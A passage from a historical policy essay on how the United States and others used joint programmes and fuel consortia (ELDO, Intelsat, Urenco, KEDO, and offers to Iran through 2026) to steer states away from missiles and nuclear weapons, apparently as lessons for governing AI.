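Rockets looked more promising because space programmes were expensive and, after the Soviet satellites, prestigious. A European Space Agency history describes how Britain persuaded France, West Germany and Italy to join ELDO. The members divided work on the three-stage rocket, later named Europa, by country. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, while Italy built the test satellite. The engineers stayed in their national firms and laboratories, so the joint body never had a workforce that it could keep away from national programmes.

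The launcher technology was also close to missile technology. Sebesta, in *Choosing its own way*, explains that engineers can turn a satellite launcher into a nuclear missile with some adjustments, mostly to the guidance system and the re-entry vehicle, which carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. American officials who wanted to help ELDO therefore had to be sure that they were not also helping the French missile programme.

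American policy already forbade that. In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) barred assistance, directly or through third parties, to French nuclear warheads and strategic delivery systems. The ban covered sales, joint research and exchanges between companies. The policy opposed new nuclear forces except those assigned to NATO, which left room for a joint force. ELDO was an obvious third party. France paid almost 24 per cent of its budget, and in April 1966 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, warned that France's role in the European space organisations raised "special problems".

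James Webb, the head of NASA, drew a different conclusion that month. He wrote to the State Department that rapid European progress on rockets might soon make many American controls out of date. He suggested guarding only a few critical items, such as advanced guidance and re-entry systems, and using everything else to stimulate space work abroad. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had taken a similar position in March, when he told the Space Council that he wanted to work out what each country could do and then push it to use that capacity "to the limit" on space.

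In a telegram sent to seven embassies in George Ball's name on 20 April 1966, the State Department applied this reasoning to ELDO. Officials argued that joint rocket programmes absorbed engineers and money, and were also more open than national ones and easier to bring under international control. They feared that if ELDO broke up, some members might turn to national rockets and missile fuels. Krige stresses the coherence of Ball's argument, which distinguished launchers from missiles by their fuel and associated launchers with multinational organisations and missiles with national ones.

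Washington had already helped ELDO obtain one of the fuels it hoped to steer the Europeans away from. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1966), sent that June, lists export licences for UDMH, which it calls a storable liquid fuel, among the help ELDO had received. Washington had also licensed an American company to help with hydrogen and oxygen, which are not storable. American officials hoped that work on hydrogen-oxygen engines would draw French resources away from the country's nuclear force, which relied on solid fuel.

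### What kept Britain in

ELDO almost collapsed before the policy could be tried. Britain paid nearly 39 per cent of the budget, the largest share, and its ministers doubted the rocket was worth the money. They expected it to be obsolete by the end of the decade and thought it could not compete with American launchers on cost or performance. Anthony Wedgwood Benn, who became minister of technology in 1966, later said he was "very much alarmed" that people might excuse a project from economic tests because it was European.

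American officials told the British of their concerns before an ELDO meeting on 28 April. According to a telegram from Paris, in the same State Department files as Goodby's memorandum, the only new argument that made any impression on Prime Minister Harold Wilson was that the United States might cooperate with ELDO. The telegram's sources said this had been enough to reverse a British decision to leave. The meeting gave ELDO six more weeks.

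In May, British diplomats asked the Americans to keep urging Britain to stay in ELDO. The Foreign Office wanted to stay for the sake of Britain's relations with the Common Market, and an official at the Washington embassy suggested that Secretary of State Dean Rusk tell a visiting British minister how much the United States hoped Britain would remain. So the apparent American pressure on London came partly from one side of an argument within the British government. On 3 June the embassy nevertheless reported that Britain would announce its withdrawal.

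Britain stayed in the end, but probably not because the American offer had worked a second time. Krige, who used European as well as American archives, found that ministers changed their minds because leaving would have brought ruinous fines. Rusk had told the British and Italian foreign ministers in early June that Washington was ready to help, but British ministers distrusted the offer, which they saw as a "trap" that would let Washington control Britain's freedom of action. The American hint probably accounts only for the six-week delay.

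President Johnson did not approve the full offer until 29 July. The policy that Rostow circulated as Memorandum 354 was fairly generous. NASA would train ELDO's managers, open its test facilities and appoint an office to help. ELDO could receive technology from the Atlas rocket, along with advice on separating stages and placing satellites in high orbit. It could buy the unclassified guidance package of a small American launcher. Later it might learn from the Centaur, an upper stage that burned hydrogen. A special export procedure would give ELDO's orders priority over those of European national rocket programmes. This was an attempt to make the joint programme easier to work in than a national one.

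The help that followed was smaller. In early 1967 an ELDO team visited NASA to ask how to put a satellite into geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator. Two of the team's four members came from SEREB, the company that managed the development of France's ballistic missiles. Their questions had little military value, but the visit shows how hard it was to separate ELDO's engineers from French missile engineers. NASA later avoided giving technical comments on ELDO's plans for high-energy upper stages.

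### French missiles and the end of ELDO

No joint programme stopped or visibly slowed France's development of ballistic missiles. France tested its first ballistic missiles for nuclear warheads in 1967. By the end of 1971 it had missiles in silos in the south of the country and on its first missile submarine. The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States later noted that France had gone on to produce several types of both submarine-launched and intermediate-range missiles.

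The Dutch report said that the French military would welcome ELDO's break-up. This is at most evidence that some officers wanted a larger budget, and it does not show that ELDO had delayed a missile. France's missiles also entered service before ELDO closed, so there was no later revival of missile work from which to infer what ELDO had delayed.

ELDO also failed with its own rocket, which never put a satellite into orbit. In July 1966 its members agreed to build a more powerful version, Europa II. At French insistence, they moved the launch site from Australia to Kourou in French Guiana, where France was building its own base. Europa II failed on its first flight in November 1971, and the members cancelled it in April 1973.

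The effect on the other members is harder to judge because there was less to restrain. West Germany had no ballistic missile programme, and Britain had given up its own before ELDO existed. Italy, however, chose solid fuel for its Alfa missile after years in ELDO, even though American officials had hoped ELDO would keep it from that technology.

In Nuti and colleagues, Krige blames the policy's failure mainly on Washington. Positive disarmament required the State Department to work closely with NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, and fear of leaking technology made that impossible. Wellerstein gives more weight to the role of the Europeans, who understood what the Americans were doing and adjusted the bargains to suit themselves. Both explanations fit ELDO, because American agencies offered less than McNamara and Webb had wanted, and even a larger offer would have gone to a French government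 determined to have missiles.

American officials also proposed positive disarmament for India and Japan after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Japan has never built a bomb. India accepted American help with space research but continued its nuclear programme and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Japan also had an American security guarantee, which India lacked, so the difference in outcome is weak evidence about the effect of space cooperation. Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer, suspects that the policy can work only with allies, because a sponsor needs existing ties to the people whose work it hopes to redirect. Krige disagrees, and also disputes statistical work linking civil nuclear assistance to weapons programmes.

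### Intelsat and its rivals

At the same time, American officials were trying to protect Intelsat, the single global satellite system that some writers now propose as a model for AI. Its first satellite in geostationary orbit, Early Bird, showed in 1965 that the business could be profitable.

The United States dominated Intelsat. Each member's votes depended on its investment, which in turn depended on its expected traffic. Comsat, the American company that managed Intelsat, started with 61 per cent of the votes, while all the European members together had 30 per cent. Comsat could therefore block any decision. American firms were also well ahead in the technology and won most of the contracts. By 1972 the United States supplied 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital, but American companies received 92 per cent of Intelsat's spending.

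Europeans who wanted their own communications satellites needed American parts or an American rocket. In September 1965, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (Bundy, 1965) conveyed President Johnson's approval of a policy on such requests. The United States would not give help that significantly encouraged separate foreign systems, and it required written assurances that any help would be used only for purposes consistent with Intelsat's rules. Allies could use the American military satellite system for their defence needs.

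This worked against positive disarmament. European industry wanted communications satellites more than any other part of space because they might make money. In late 1965 NASA instead offered Europe a joint scientific mission to Jupiter or the sun. A French official told the American ambassador that it was only "a bone to nibble on", and the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), ELDO's sister body for scientific satellites, declined the offer in 1966. A European report on the ELDO crisis in June 1966 accused Washington of trying to protect its satellite monopoly and of making Europeans choose between the American project and ELDO. The State Department told its embassies to deny this, although the policy of protecting Intelsat made the accusation plausible.

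Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes, warned in May 1966 that the European crisis might end in "a total redirection of European space effort in competition with the United States". According to another NASA paper, Intelsat would be healthy only if its main members felt they were partners and not "puppets".

The revised policy of July 1967, which Rostow (1967) circulated as *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, was more flexible in tone. It began with a commitment to international cooperation in space, and officials would consider each request separately. But they could still refuse satellites, rockets, detailed drawings, manufacturing methods and launches to anyone whose plans conflicted with the single global system, and they did not have to believe an applicant's stated intentions. A European government planning a satellite could not know in advance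 whether Washington would launch it.

### Did the launch rules create Ariane?

The first test was Symphonie, an experimental communications satellite that France and West Germany were building together. In 1968 its managers asked NASA to launch two of the satellites. NASA replied that October that it would, for a fee, if both sides could agree that the satellites were experimental. The managers read this as a refusal to launch any later commercial satellite, and they backed a European rocket even though it would cost more and might not work.

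By then American officials had begun to see a European rocket as an obstacle. In 1969 Thomas Paine, NASA's administrator, invited Europe to help build the Space Shuttle and other projects planned to follow the moon landings. He told President Nixon that if Europe abandoned its "trouble-plagued and obsolescent" launcher, it would have money for more constructive cooperation. Three years earlier the State Department had wanted European money to go into the joint rocket so that it would not go into national missiles, but NASA now wanted that money to go into the Shuttle.

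Europe could not afford both to join the Shuttle programme and to build its own launcher. Washington asked it to pay at least 10 per cent of the Shuttle's expected $10 billion cost, and the chief European negotiator, Théodore Lefèvre, pointed out that a European launcher would cost roughly the same amount. Europe would give up its own launcher only if it could count on buying American launches.

In October 1970 the American under secretary of state, U. Alexis Johnson, promised that the United States would launch a European communications satellite unless Intelsat found against it. The Europeans took this to mean that two thirds of Intelsat's 77 members would have to vote against the satellite to block it. But in February 1971 Johnson wrote that two thirds would have to vote in favour. If every member voted, Europe would have needed 26 votes under its own interpretation and 52 under Johnson's.

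Comsat and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the change. George Low, NASA's acting administrator, warned beforehand that the change would "effectively kill" European participation in the Shuttle unless Washington promised to support the European satellite. Clay Whitehead, who ran a new White House office for telecommunications, thought the whole plan would give away American space technology at "10 cents on the dollar". The terms the United States offered Europe depended on which agency was prevailing in Washington.

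In September 1971 the United States offered launches whether or not Europe joined the Shuttle programme, but kept the two-thirds rule for satellites that might compete with Intelsat. It also refused to support a European system that carried more than television to North Africa and the Middle East. That December ESRO's governing council approved a communications satellite programme and agreed that members would prefer a European launcher if it cost no more than 125 per cent of the price of a foreign one. If the United States refused to launch, they would accept whatever the European launcher cost, including its development.

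This is unusually good evidence because the Europeans wrote the effect of an American refusal into their own decision. A new European rocket would have been hard to justify under a 25 per cent limit on its premium over American prices, since estimates in the 1960s had put ELDO's launchers at about twice the price of American ones. A refusal removed that limit. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, went further, arguing that France could never have won agreement to build the rocket if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without conditions.

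Lebeau's claim probably gives the United States too much credit. France and Belgium supported a European launcher throughout, whatever Washington offered. In October 1972 President Nixon promised to launch satellites that were peaceful and consistent with international agreements, although Europeans worried about how he would apply the second condition. The decision of July 1973 also depended on a trade among European governments. France got its rocket, later called Ariane, West Germany got Spacelab, a laboratory to fly in the American Shuttle, and Britain got a maritime communications satellite. Without Spacelab and the maritime satellite, the other governments might well have refused to pay for a French design.

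The launch restrictions strengthened the French argument while other governments were undecided, and may have tipped a close decision. They did not keep Europe dependent on American rockets. Ariane first flew in December 1979 and later won most of the world's commercial launch market.

When ELDO collapsed, it was replaced by another joint body, the European Space Agency, and not by the national rockets that State Department officials had feared in 1966. France could not afford a large launcher alone and needed partners who would also be customers. The agency's rocket was civil, although its designers drew on France's national launcher, Diamant, and used storable liquid fuel in the main stages. The French missile programme continued separately.

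### Urenco

The United States had less influence over uranium centrifuges because it had not developed the best ones. American scientists had studied the method during the Second World War and put it aside. German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union made it practical in the 1950s. One of them, Gernot Zippe, was free to go home after Stalin's death, and no secrecy rules stopped him from explaining the basic design in several Western countries. By the 1960s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were working on centrifuges.

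The three governments wanted to combine their work, but Britain had promised not to use knowledge it had obtained from the United States. American scientists inspected the British machines and found them "primitive". The US government then declared that Britain had kept its promise, despite what Rabinowitz, in Nuti and colleagues, calls "glaring evidence to the contrary". The weak British design was no commercial threat, and Washington feared that pressing the three countries too hard would turn them against the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

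In March 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty at Almelo, in the Netherlands, to develop and run centrifuges together. They set up a company, Urenco, in 1971. It is both a joint development body and a supply consortium, since it builds the technology and sells enriched uranium. A committee of the three governments supervises the work and decides unanimously, so no member can change the terms alone. The first plants were at Almelo and at Capenhurst in England. West Germany did not open a commercial plant on its own territory until 1985, at Gronau.

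Urenco therefore gave West Germany access to enrichment without sole control of it. To obtain highly enriched uranium, a West German government would have had to use plants in other countries or break the treaty in view of its partners and their inspectors. This constraint was more durable than the Multilateral Force would have been, because West Germany also gained a profitable industry from Urenco.

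Whether the offer of a partnership stopped Bonn from building a national enrichment industry is less clear. West Germany had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty four months before Almelo, and its 1954 promise not to make nuclear weapons on its territory still stood. Sharing the cost also made commercial sense. The partnership also brought West Germany closer to being able to build a weapon, since its engineers gained experience of enrichment. Urenco suggests that joint ownership can make a sensitive technology safer to hold, but it is weaker evidence that joint ownership can persuade a state to do without the technology.

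Urenco's greatest failure was the leak of centrifuge designs to Pakistan, a country outside the partnership. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked on the centrifuges. In 1974 he helped to translate German design papers at Almelo. He went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts. Pakistan used this information to enrich uranium for its nuclear weapons, which it tested in 1998. Wellerstein blames the leak on lax security at the Dutch plant.

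The partnership brought German designs to a place where Khan could read them, and it spread the work among more firms, each with its own staff and subcontractors. A Dutch national programme with the same security might also have leaked, and Khan would still have seen Dutch machines. The treaty's controls were aimed at the three governments, but an employee could copy a drawing without any of those governments doing anything wrong. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran, and Iran's first centrifuges descended from a design he had taken from the Netherlands.

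## Fuel and reactor consortia offered to North Korea and Iran

North Korea and Iran, two of Khan's customers, said they wanted nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Other governments responded by offering them reactors or fuel through an international consortium. In return, each country would give up the plants that could also make material for a bomb.

A government that wants only electricity should find such an offer attractive, because a country with one or two reactors can usually buy fuel for much less than it would cost to make its own. Some officials therefore treat a refusal as a sign that the country wants a bomb. But a government may also refuse because it doesn't trust the foreign supplier, which can stop deliveries in a political quarrel and leave its reactors without fuel.

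A refusal is stronger evidence that a state wants a bomb when the offered supply is reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that outsiders think a state is equally likely to want a bomb or only energy, and that a state wanting a bomb would refuse nine times in ten. If the supply is unreliable, a state that wants only energy might refuse six times in ten, and a refusal then raises the probability that the state wants a bomb from 50 per cent to 60. If the supply is so reliable that an energy-only state would refuse one time in ten, a refusal raises the probability to 90 per cent. A sponsor that wants to learn a state's aims from its answer therefore has to make an offer that an energy-only state could accept.

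Many governments fall between the two types. They may want the ability to build a weapon quickly, national prestige or something to bargain with, and supplying them with fuel would provide none of these.

### Two reactors for North Korea

By the early 1990s North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, a plant to separate it, and two much larger reactors under construction. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and in 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. In the spring of 1994 its engineers unloaded spent fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs. The United States seriously considered using force, according to GlobalSecurity's *1994 Agreed Framework*.

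Former president Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang that June and found Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, willing to negotiate. On 21 October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva. North Korea promised to freeze its three reactors and its reprocessing plant under IAEA supervision, and to dismantle them when replacement reactors were nearly finished. It also agreed to store the spent fuel safely and eventually ship it abroad.

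The United States promised to arrange the construction of two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003. These reactors are cooled with ordinary water and are less convenient for making weapons plutonium. They also need enriched fuel, which North Korea could not then make, so the fuel suppliers would have kept some control over the reactors. To replace the energy lost through the freeze, Washington would supply 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that until the first reactor was ready. It also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and both sides agreed to reduce trade barriers and open liaison offices, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

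The United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) in March 1995 to build the reactors and deliver the oil. The European Union joined its board in 1997. South Korea agreed to pay about 70 per cent of the reactors' estimated cost of $4.6 billion, and Japan about $1 billion. North Korea was a customer, not a member. It had no vote and was to repay the cost of the reactors over 20 years without interest. KEDO is therefore a weaker test of shared ownership than Urenco.

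Each side could withhold something the other wanted until late in the process. North Korea could leave its old reactors standing and keep its spent fuel in the country. It could also put off a full inspection of its past plutonium production until much of the construction was complete. KEDO would deliver the key nuclear components only after that inspection. This sequence protected each side if the other broke its promises, but a long delay in construction would delay almost everything else.

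### Eight years of delay

The first problem was money. President Clinton had made an executive agreement, not a treaty, and needed Congress's support to carry it out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains. Republicans, many of whom disliked the agreement, won control of Congress less than three weeks after he made it. Oil shipments often arrived late.

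North Korea caused delays too. It objected to South Korean reactors, and one of its submarines ran aground in South Korea in 1996 while landing commandos. In 1998 it fired a long-range rocket over Japan, and the Japanese government briefly suspended its support for KEDO. A dispute over North Korean labourers' wages led KEDO to bring in workers from Uzbekistan. Aoki (2017) argues in *KEDO* that multilateral cooperation helped this unprecedented project, and it did give South Korea and Japan a reason to keep paying. But KEDO did not pour the concrete for the first reactor until August 2002, a year before both reactors were due to be finished.

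During these years North Korea was secretly buying centrifuge technology from Khan. In October 2002 American diplomats confronted officials in Pyongyang and reported that the North Koreans had admitted to an enrichment programme. North Korea later denied this. The inspectors at Yongbyon were verifying the plutonium freeze and had no way to find a centrifuge workshop elsewhere. But in the Agreed Framework North Korea had also affirmed its commitment to a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both countries promised not to have enrichment plants.

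KEDO's board stopped the oil shipments in November 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and restarted the reactor soon after. KEDO suspended construction on 1 December 2003, and the two sides then argued over who owned the equipment at the site, according to NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization*. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, five months after KEDO abandoned the reactors.

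### What the freeze restrained

The effects varied across North Korea's weapons work:

| Part of the programme | 1994 to 2002 | After the oil stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Small reactor at Yongbyon | Idle, with inspectors present | Restarted in early 2003 |
| About 8,000 spent fuel rods | In storage, with inspectors present | Reprocessed for plutonium |
| Two larger reactors | No construction | Never finished |
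| Uranium enrichment | Secret purchases and development | Centrifuge plant shown to American visitors in 2010 |
| Ballistic missiles | Development continued | Development continued |

North Korea's plutonium freeze is the clearest example of restraint in the cases so far. Inspectors saw an existing programme stop, and it restarted within months of the oil deliveries ending. By American estimates, the two larger, unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for about 30 bombs a year. By 2003 they had decayed too far to be worth finishing, so part of the restraint outlasted the agreement.

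It is less clear whether the consortium's reactors restrained North Korea. The country never received one, although the prospect may have mattered. It did receive oil, a promise of better relations and relief from the danger of war. By the time the oil stopped, relations had also worsened and the danger of war had grown. President Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002, and American forces were preparing to invade Iraq. North Korea's records are closed, and its leadership may have restarted its own reactor because it had lost the oil, because it feared an attack, or for both reasons.

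KEDO blamed its May 2006 decision to end the reactor project on North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to take the required steps. North Korea accused the United States of a hostile policy and of deliberately delaying the fuel and reactors until the agreement was worthless. Quinones (2006) writes in *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* that KEDO began as a joke and failed because mistrust grew between North Korea on one side and the United States and Japan on the other.

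Another criticism is that KEDO built the reactors too slowly to force North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, to choose between electricity and a weapons programme that had not yet tested a bomb. 38 North's *KEDO* (2021) points out that he could see the progress for himself from a railway that passed close to the site. Had the reactors been almost finished, he might well have chosen the bomb, but nobody can know because they were only about a third complete.

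North Korea began buying centrifuge technology in the late 1990s, before Bush took office, so his hostility cannot explain why it started. It may have been hedging because the consortium was already behind schedule, or it may never have intended to give up the option of a bomb. Either way, the American response did harm. North Korea built its first bombs from plutonium that inspectors had been watching until the oil shipments stopped. Its enrichment effort was much less advanced at the time.

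### Iran's share in Eurodif

Iranian officials have an older grievance about foreign fuel, from before the 1979 revolution. In the early 1970s France organised Eurodif, a company to enrich uranium at Tricastin in southern France for several partner countries. Iran's shah planned many power reactors and wanted a reliable supply of fuel. In February 1975 his government agreed to lend the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion. Iran would also control 10 per cent of Eurodif's capital and could buy the same share of its enriched uranium, according to the French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989).

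Iran held its stake in Eurodif through a joint French-Iranian company called Sofidif. According to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, which held 25 per cent of Eurodif. Unlike Urenco's partners, Eurodif's foreign shareholders had no access to the enrichment technology. In *Iran owns 10 percent of French nuclear fuel plant* (2009), a spokeswoman for Areva, the French company that later ran Eurodif's plant, called Iran a "sleeping partner" and said it had never received a gram of enriched uranium from France.

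The new Iranian government broke off the arrangement first, telling France in June 1979 that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would stop buying enriched uranium. Eurodif claimed compensation, and French courts blocked repayment of the shah's loan while the dispute continued.

By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium again. A settlement with France was almost ready when Iran's foreign minister asked for enriched uranium and France refused, according to French newspapers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The newspapers noted that Iran had no working nuclear power station and so no obvious civilian use for the material. France maintained that the old contract had expired in 1990. Iran eventually got back $1.6 billion, including interest, and kept its indirect share in Eurodif. The Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign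 Enrichment* reports that Iran treats the episode as proof that it cannot rely on outside suppliers.

That account omits Iran's own cancellation in 1979. The French refusal also cannot explain why Iran began work on centrifuges, because Iran had bought centrifuge drawings from Khan's suppliers in 1987, four years earlier. But Eurodif did show that owning shares in a plant gives a country little power over its output if the plant is in another country and subject to that country's laws. Eurodif doesn't seem to have restrained the shah, since he had no enrichment plant for it to replace.

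### Russia's offer

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany. But in August 2005 it restarted a plant that converts uranium ore concentrate into gas for centrifuges, and the talks broke down.

Russia then proposed a compromise, with American and European support. Iran could keep the conversion plant permanently if it gave up enrichment at home. A joint company would enrich the uranium in Russia, under Russian control. Iran had already agreed to return spent fuel from Bushehr, its first power reactor, to Russia (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). If both arrangements had worked, Iran would have had electricity without enriching uranium or storing plutonium itself.

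Western governments wanted the joint company to replace Iranian enrichment. In Iran Watch's *Statement by Ministry Spokesman on Russia's Offer to Enrich Uranium for Iran*, a spokesman for one of them called the absence of enrichment on Iranian territory a key point of the plan, but the journalist questioning him said Iranian officials saw the company as an addition to their own programme. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had instead invited foreign companies, at the UN in September 2005, to take part in enrichment inside Iran.

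Ali Larijani, the chief Iranian negotiator, gave the Russian idea a qualified welcome in January 2006. On 4 February the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Two days later a Russian deputy foreign minister said that the joint company would be possible only if Iran stopped enrichment work again, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Says Uranium Enrichment With Iran Possible* (2006). Iran refused to stop. RIA Novosti's *Russia's uranium enrichment offer to Iran still valid* (2006) reported that by April Iran had rejected the offer because it did not want to depend on other countries for fuel.

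In June six powers, including Russia, China and the United States, tried to meet that objection. Their offer, which the UN Security Council (2006) circulated, included a partnership in an international enrichment plant in Russia, legally binding guarantees of fuel, and help setting up a reserve of up to five years' supply for Iran. Iran would still have had to close its centrifuge plant. On 6 June, the day it received the offer, Iran began feeding uranium gas into a group of 164 centrifuges, according to an IAEA report described by RFE/RL (2006).

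Iranian officials were willing to buy fuel from Russia, which began delivering it to Bushehr in December 2007, but they objected to relying on Russian fuel alone. A five-year reserve would have covered a long interruption, so the fear of losing supplies became a weaker reason to refuse the offer. Iran still had other reasons, including national pride and the option of building a weapon later.

Iran eventually accepted limits on its nuclear programme without a consortium. The 2015 nuclear deal let it enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent on its own soil, and it accepted a small stockpile and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. It kept to those limits until after the United States withdrew in 2018. By allowing some enrichment at home, the deal avoided the main obstacle that the Russian proposal had faced, although sanctions had also become much more painful since 2006.

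### A consortium in the Gulf

American and Iranian negotiators returned to the idea of a consortium in the spring of 2025. Oman raised it and the United States adopted it, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025). The New York Times had earlier reported that the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed it. Perhaps Oman and Araghchi had different versions in mind. Possible members included the United States, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Turkey, and the consortium would have sold fuel to any member that wanted civil nuclear power.

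Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, sent Iran a written proposal on 31 May. *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) describes a two-stage plan. Iran could continue enriching at low levels while the consortium built its plants, and the United States would help Iran obtain power reactors. Once Iran began to receive any of these benefits, it would have to stop all enrichment at home. The proposal did not specify which sanctions the United States would lift.

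Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025) reports that in the early stage Iran would also temporarily reduce its enrichment to 3 per cent and stop work at its underground plants for a period to be negotiated. The text was unclear about where the consortium would enrich uranium, but American officials had said that it could not be in Iran. A senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium inside Iran might deserve consideration, while one outside was "certainly doomed to fail".

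Negotiators looked for a site that each side could describe in its own way. Omani and Saudi officials discussed an island in the Persian Gulf, and Iranian negotiators planned to ask for one of Iran's own, such as Kish or Qeshm. An Iranian island would have kept enrichment on Iranian territory but made it much easier to monitor than in a plant inside a mountain. Under another proposal, reported by Sinaiee (2025) in *Island vibes?*, Iran would operate a plant in Oman under IAEA supervision, while Saudi Arabia would process the ore and store the enriched uranium. This would have kept Iran's engineers employed without giving Iran control of the site or the product.

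An Iranian official told Fassihi and colleagues that the government feared many of its best nuclear scientists would leave if they had no work while waiting for the consortium to form. Iran would then have given up lasting expertise for a plant that did not exist.

On 4 June Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei rejected the proposal and said stopping enrichment in Iran was out of the question. Araghchi still expected more talks. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, two days before the next round, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Further bargaining might have produced an agreement to base the consortium on an Iranian island, but the two sides were far apart and the American position was as likely to harden as to soften.

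While the offer was open, it did not visibly slow Iran's programme. According to the IAEA, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew from about 275 kilograms in February 2025 to about 441 kilograms on 13 June. Iran could have been building leverage for negotiations or moving closer to a bomb.

### Free fuel as a test of intent

In February 2026 the United States and Iran held three rounds of talks through Omani mediators. American officials have given different accounts of the US offer. Witkoff said that Iran would have stopped enriching uranium for ten years while the United States paid for its fuel, according to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*. Iran International reported the White House press secretary as saying that Iran would have permanently dismantled its enrichment plants, and that the United States would have lifted sanctions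 and supported a joint civil nuclear programme with American investment.

Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it on its own soil, at up to 20 per cent, for reactors it planned to build. It also offered not to accumulate enriched uranium gas and to accept broad IAEA oversight. Araghchi rejected free fuel, calling it an assault on Iran's dignity. Witkoff later told reporters that this rejection was a "tell" that had convinced him Iran really wanted enrichment itself. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after the last round of talks.

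Kelsey Davenport disputes Witkoff's reasoning in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026). Iran had long regarded enrichment as a sovereign right under the NPT, so its refusal was predictable whatever its intentions. It also had reason to doubt the United States as a supplier, because Trump had withdrawn from the 2015 deal and had joined Israel's strikes the previous June while diplomacy was under way. Supplying American fuel would have required a nuclear cooperation agreement that Congress could block, and Davenport finds no sign that Witkoff explained how he would overcome that obstacle.

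Khamenei had made the same complaint about American reliability in 2025, recalling that the United States had refused to sell Iran fuel enriched to 20 per cent for the Tehran research reactor, according to the Tehran Times' *Leader*. Iran began making that fuel itself in 2010, after a plan to exchange some of its uranium for foreign fuel collapsed. The United States blamed Iran for the collapse, but Iranian officials could cite the episode to show that Iran needed its own plant.

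Davenport is right that the refusal was weak evidence of whether Iran was building a bomb. American intelligence agencies had judged in 2025 that it was not. But her analysis does not make Iran's position look purely civil, since she calls its reactor plan probably too ambitious and its proposed limits too loose to be an effective barrier to a weapon. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which no power reactor uses, was stronger evidence of military interest, and Iran had accumulated it before anyone offered free fuel.

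North Korea's behaviour also weakens the argument that refusing an offer reveals a country's intent. It accepted reactors and oil and let inspectors monitor its plutonium plants, but it still bought centrifuges and went on to build bombs. An official who judged the two countries by their answers to an offer would have trusted North Korea over Iran.

### Where the consortium stands in late 2026

Since the war began, talks have focused on Iran's existing uranium. In May Iran offered to send some of its highly enriched uranium to a third country but would not dismantle its plants, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Makes New Offer on Uranium in Response to US, WSJ Says* (2026). In June the two governments agreed on a memorandum requiring Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US officials say Iran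 deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Negotiators had 60 days to reach a final agreement. The United States resumed large-scale strikes on 8 July, accusing Iran of breaking the terms on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

In September, Iran offered both to dilute highly enriched uranium and to transfer it to a third party, according to *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (Harisi, 2026). The American position on enrichment appeared to change in November. *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relays a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington would accept enrichment inside Iran to 3.67 per cent, the same ceiling as in the 2015 deal, under a Pakistani and Qatari proposal. The report relies on unnamed sources, and neither government has confirmed an agreement.

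Trump has since said that the United States is not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" (Business Standard, *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*). On 5 December he said he was waiting for Iran to act (TASS, *US waiting for Iran's next move on ending war*). Press accounts of the autumn proposals describe limits on enrichment, the removal or dilution of uranium, and the release of frozen money, but no regional consortium. An article in Responsible Statecraft argues for one on the grounds that it would give the Gulf states fuel for their own reactors and a stake in keeping the peace. If Washington now accepts limited enrichment in Iran, a consortium is no longer needed to hide the disagreement over where enrichment takes place, and its remaining use would be to put foreign partners inside the plant.

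### The IAEA fuel bank

The IAEA already keeps a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that fear losing their supplies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative started the project in 2006 with an offer of $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett, on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010. The bank opened in 2017 and received 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in late 2019, enough to run one large reactor for about three years.

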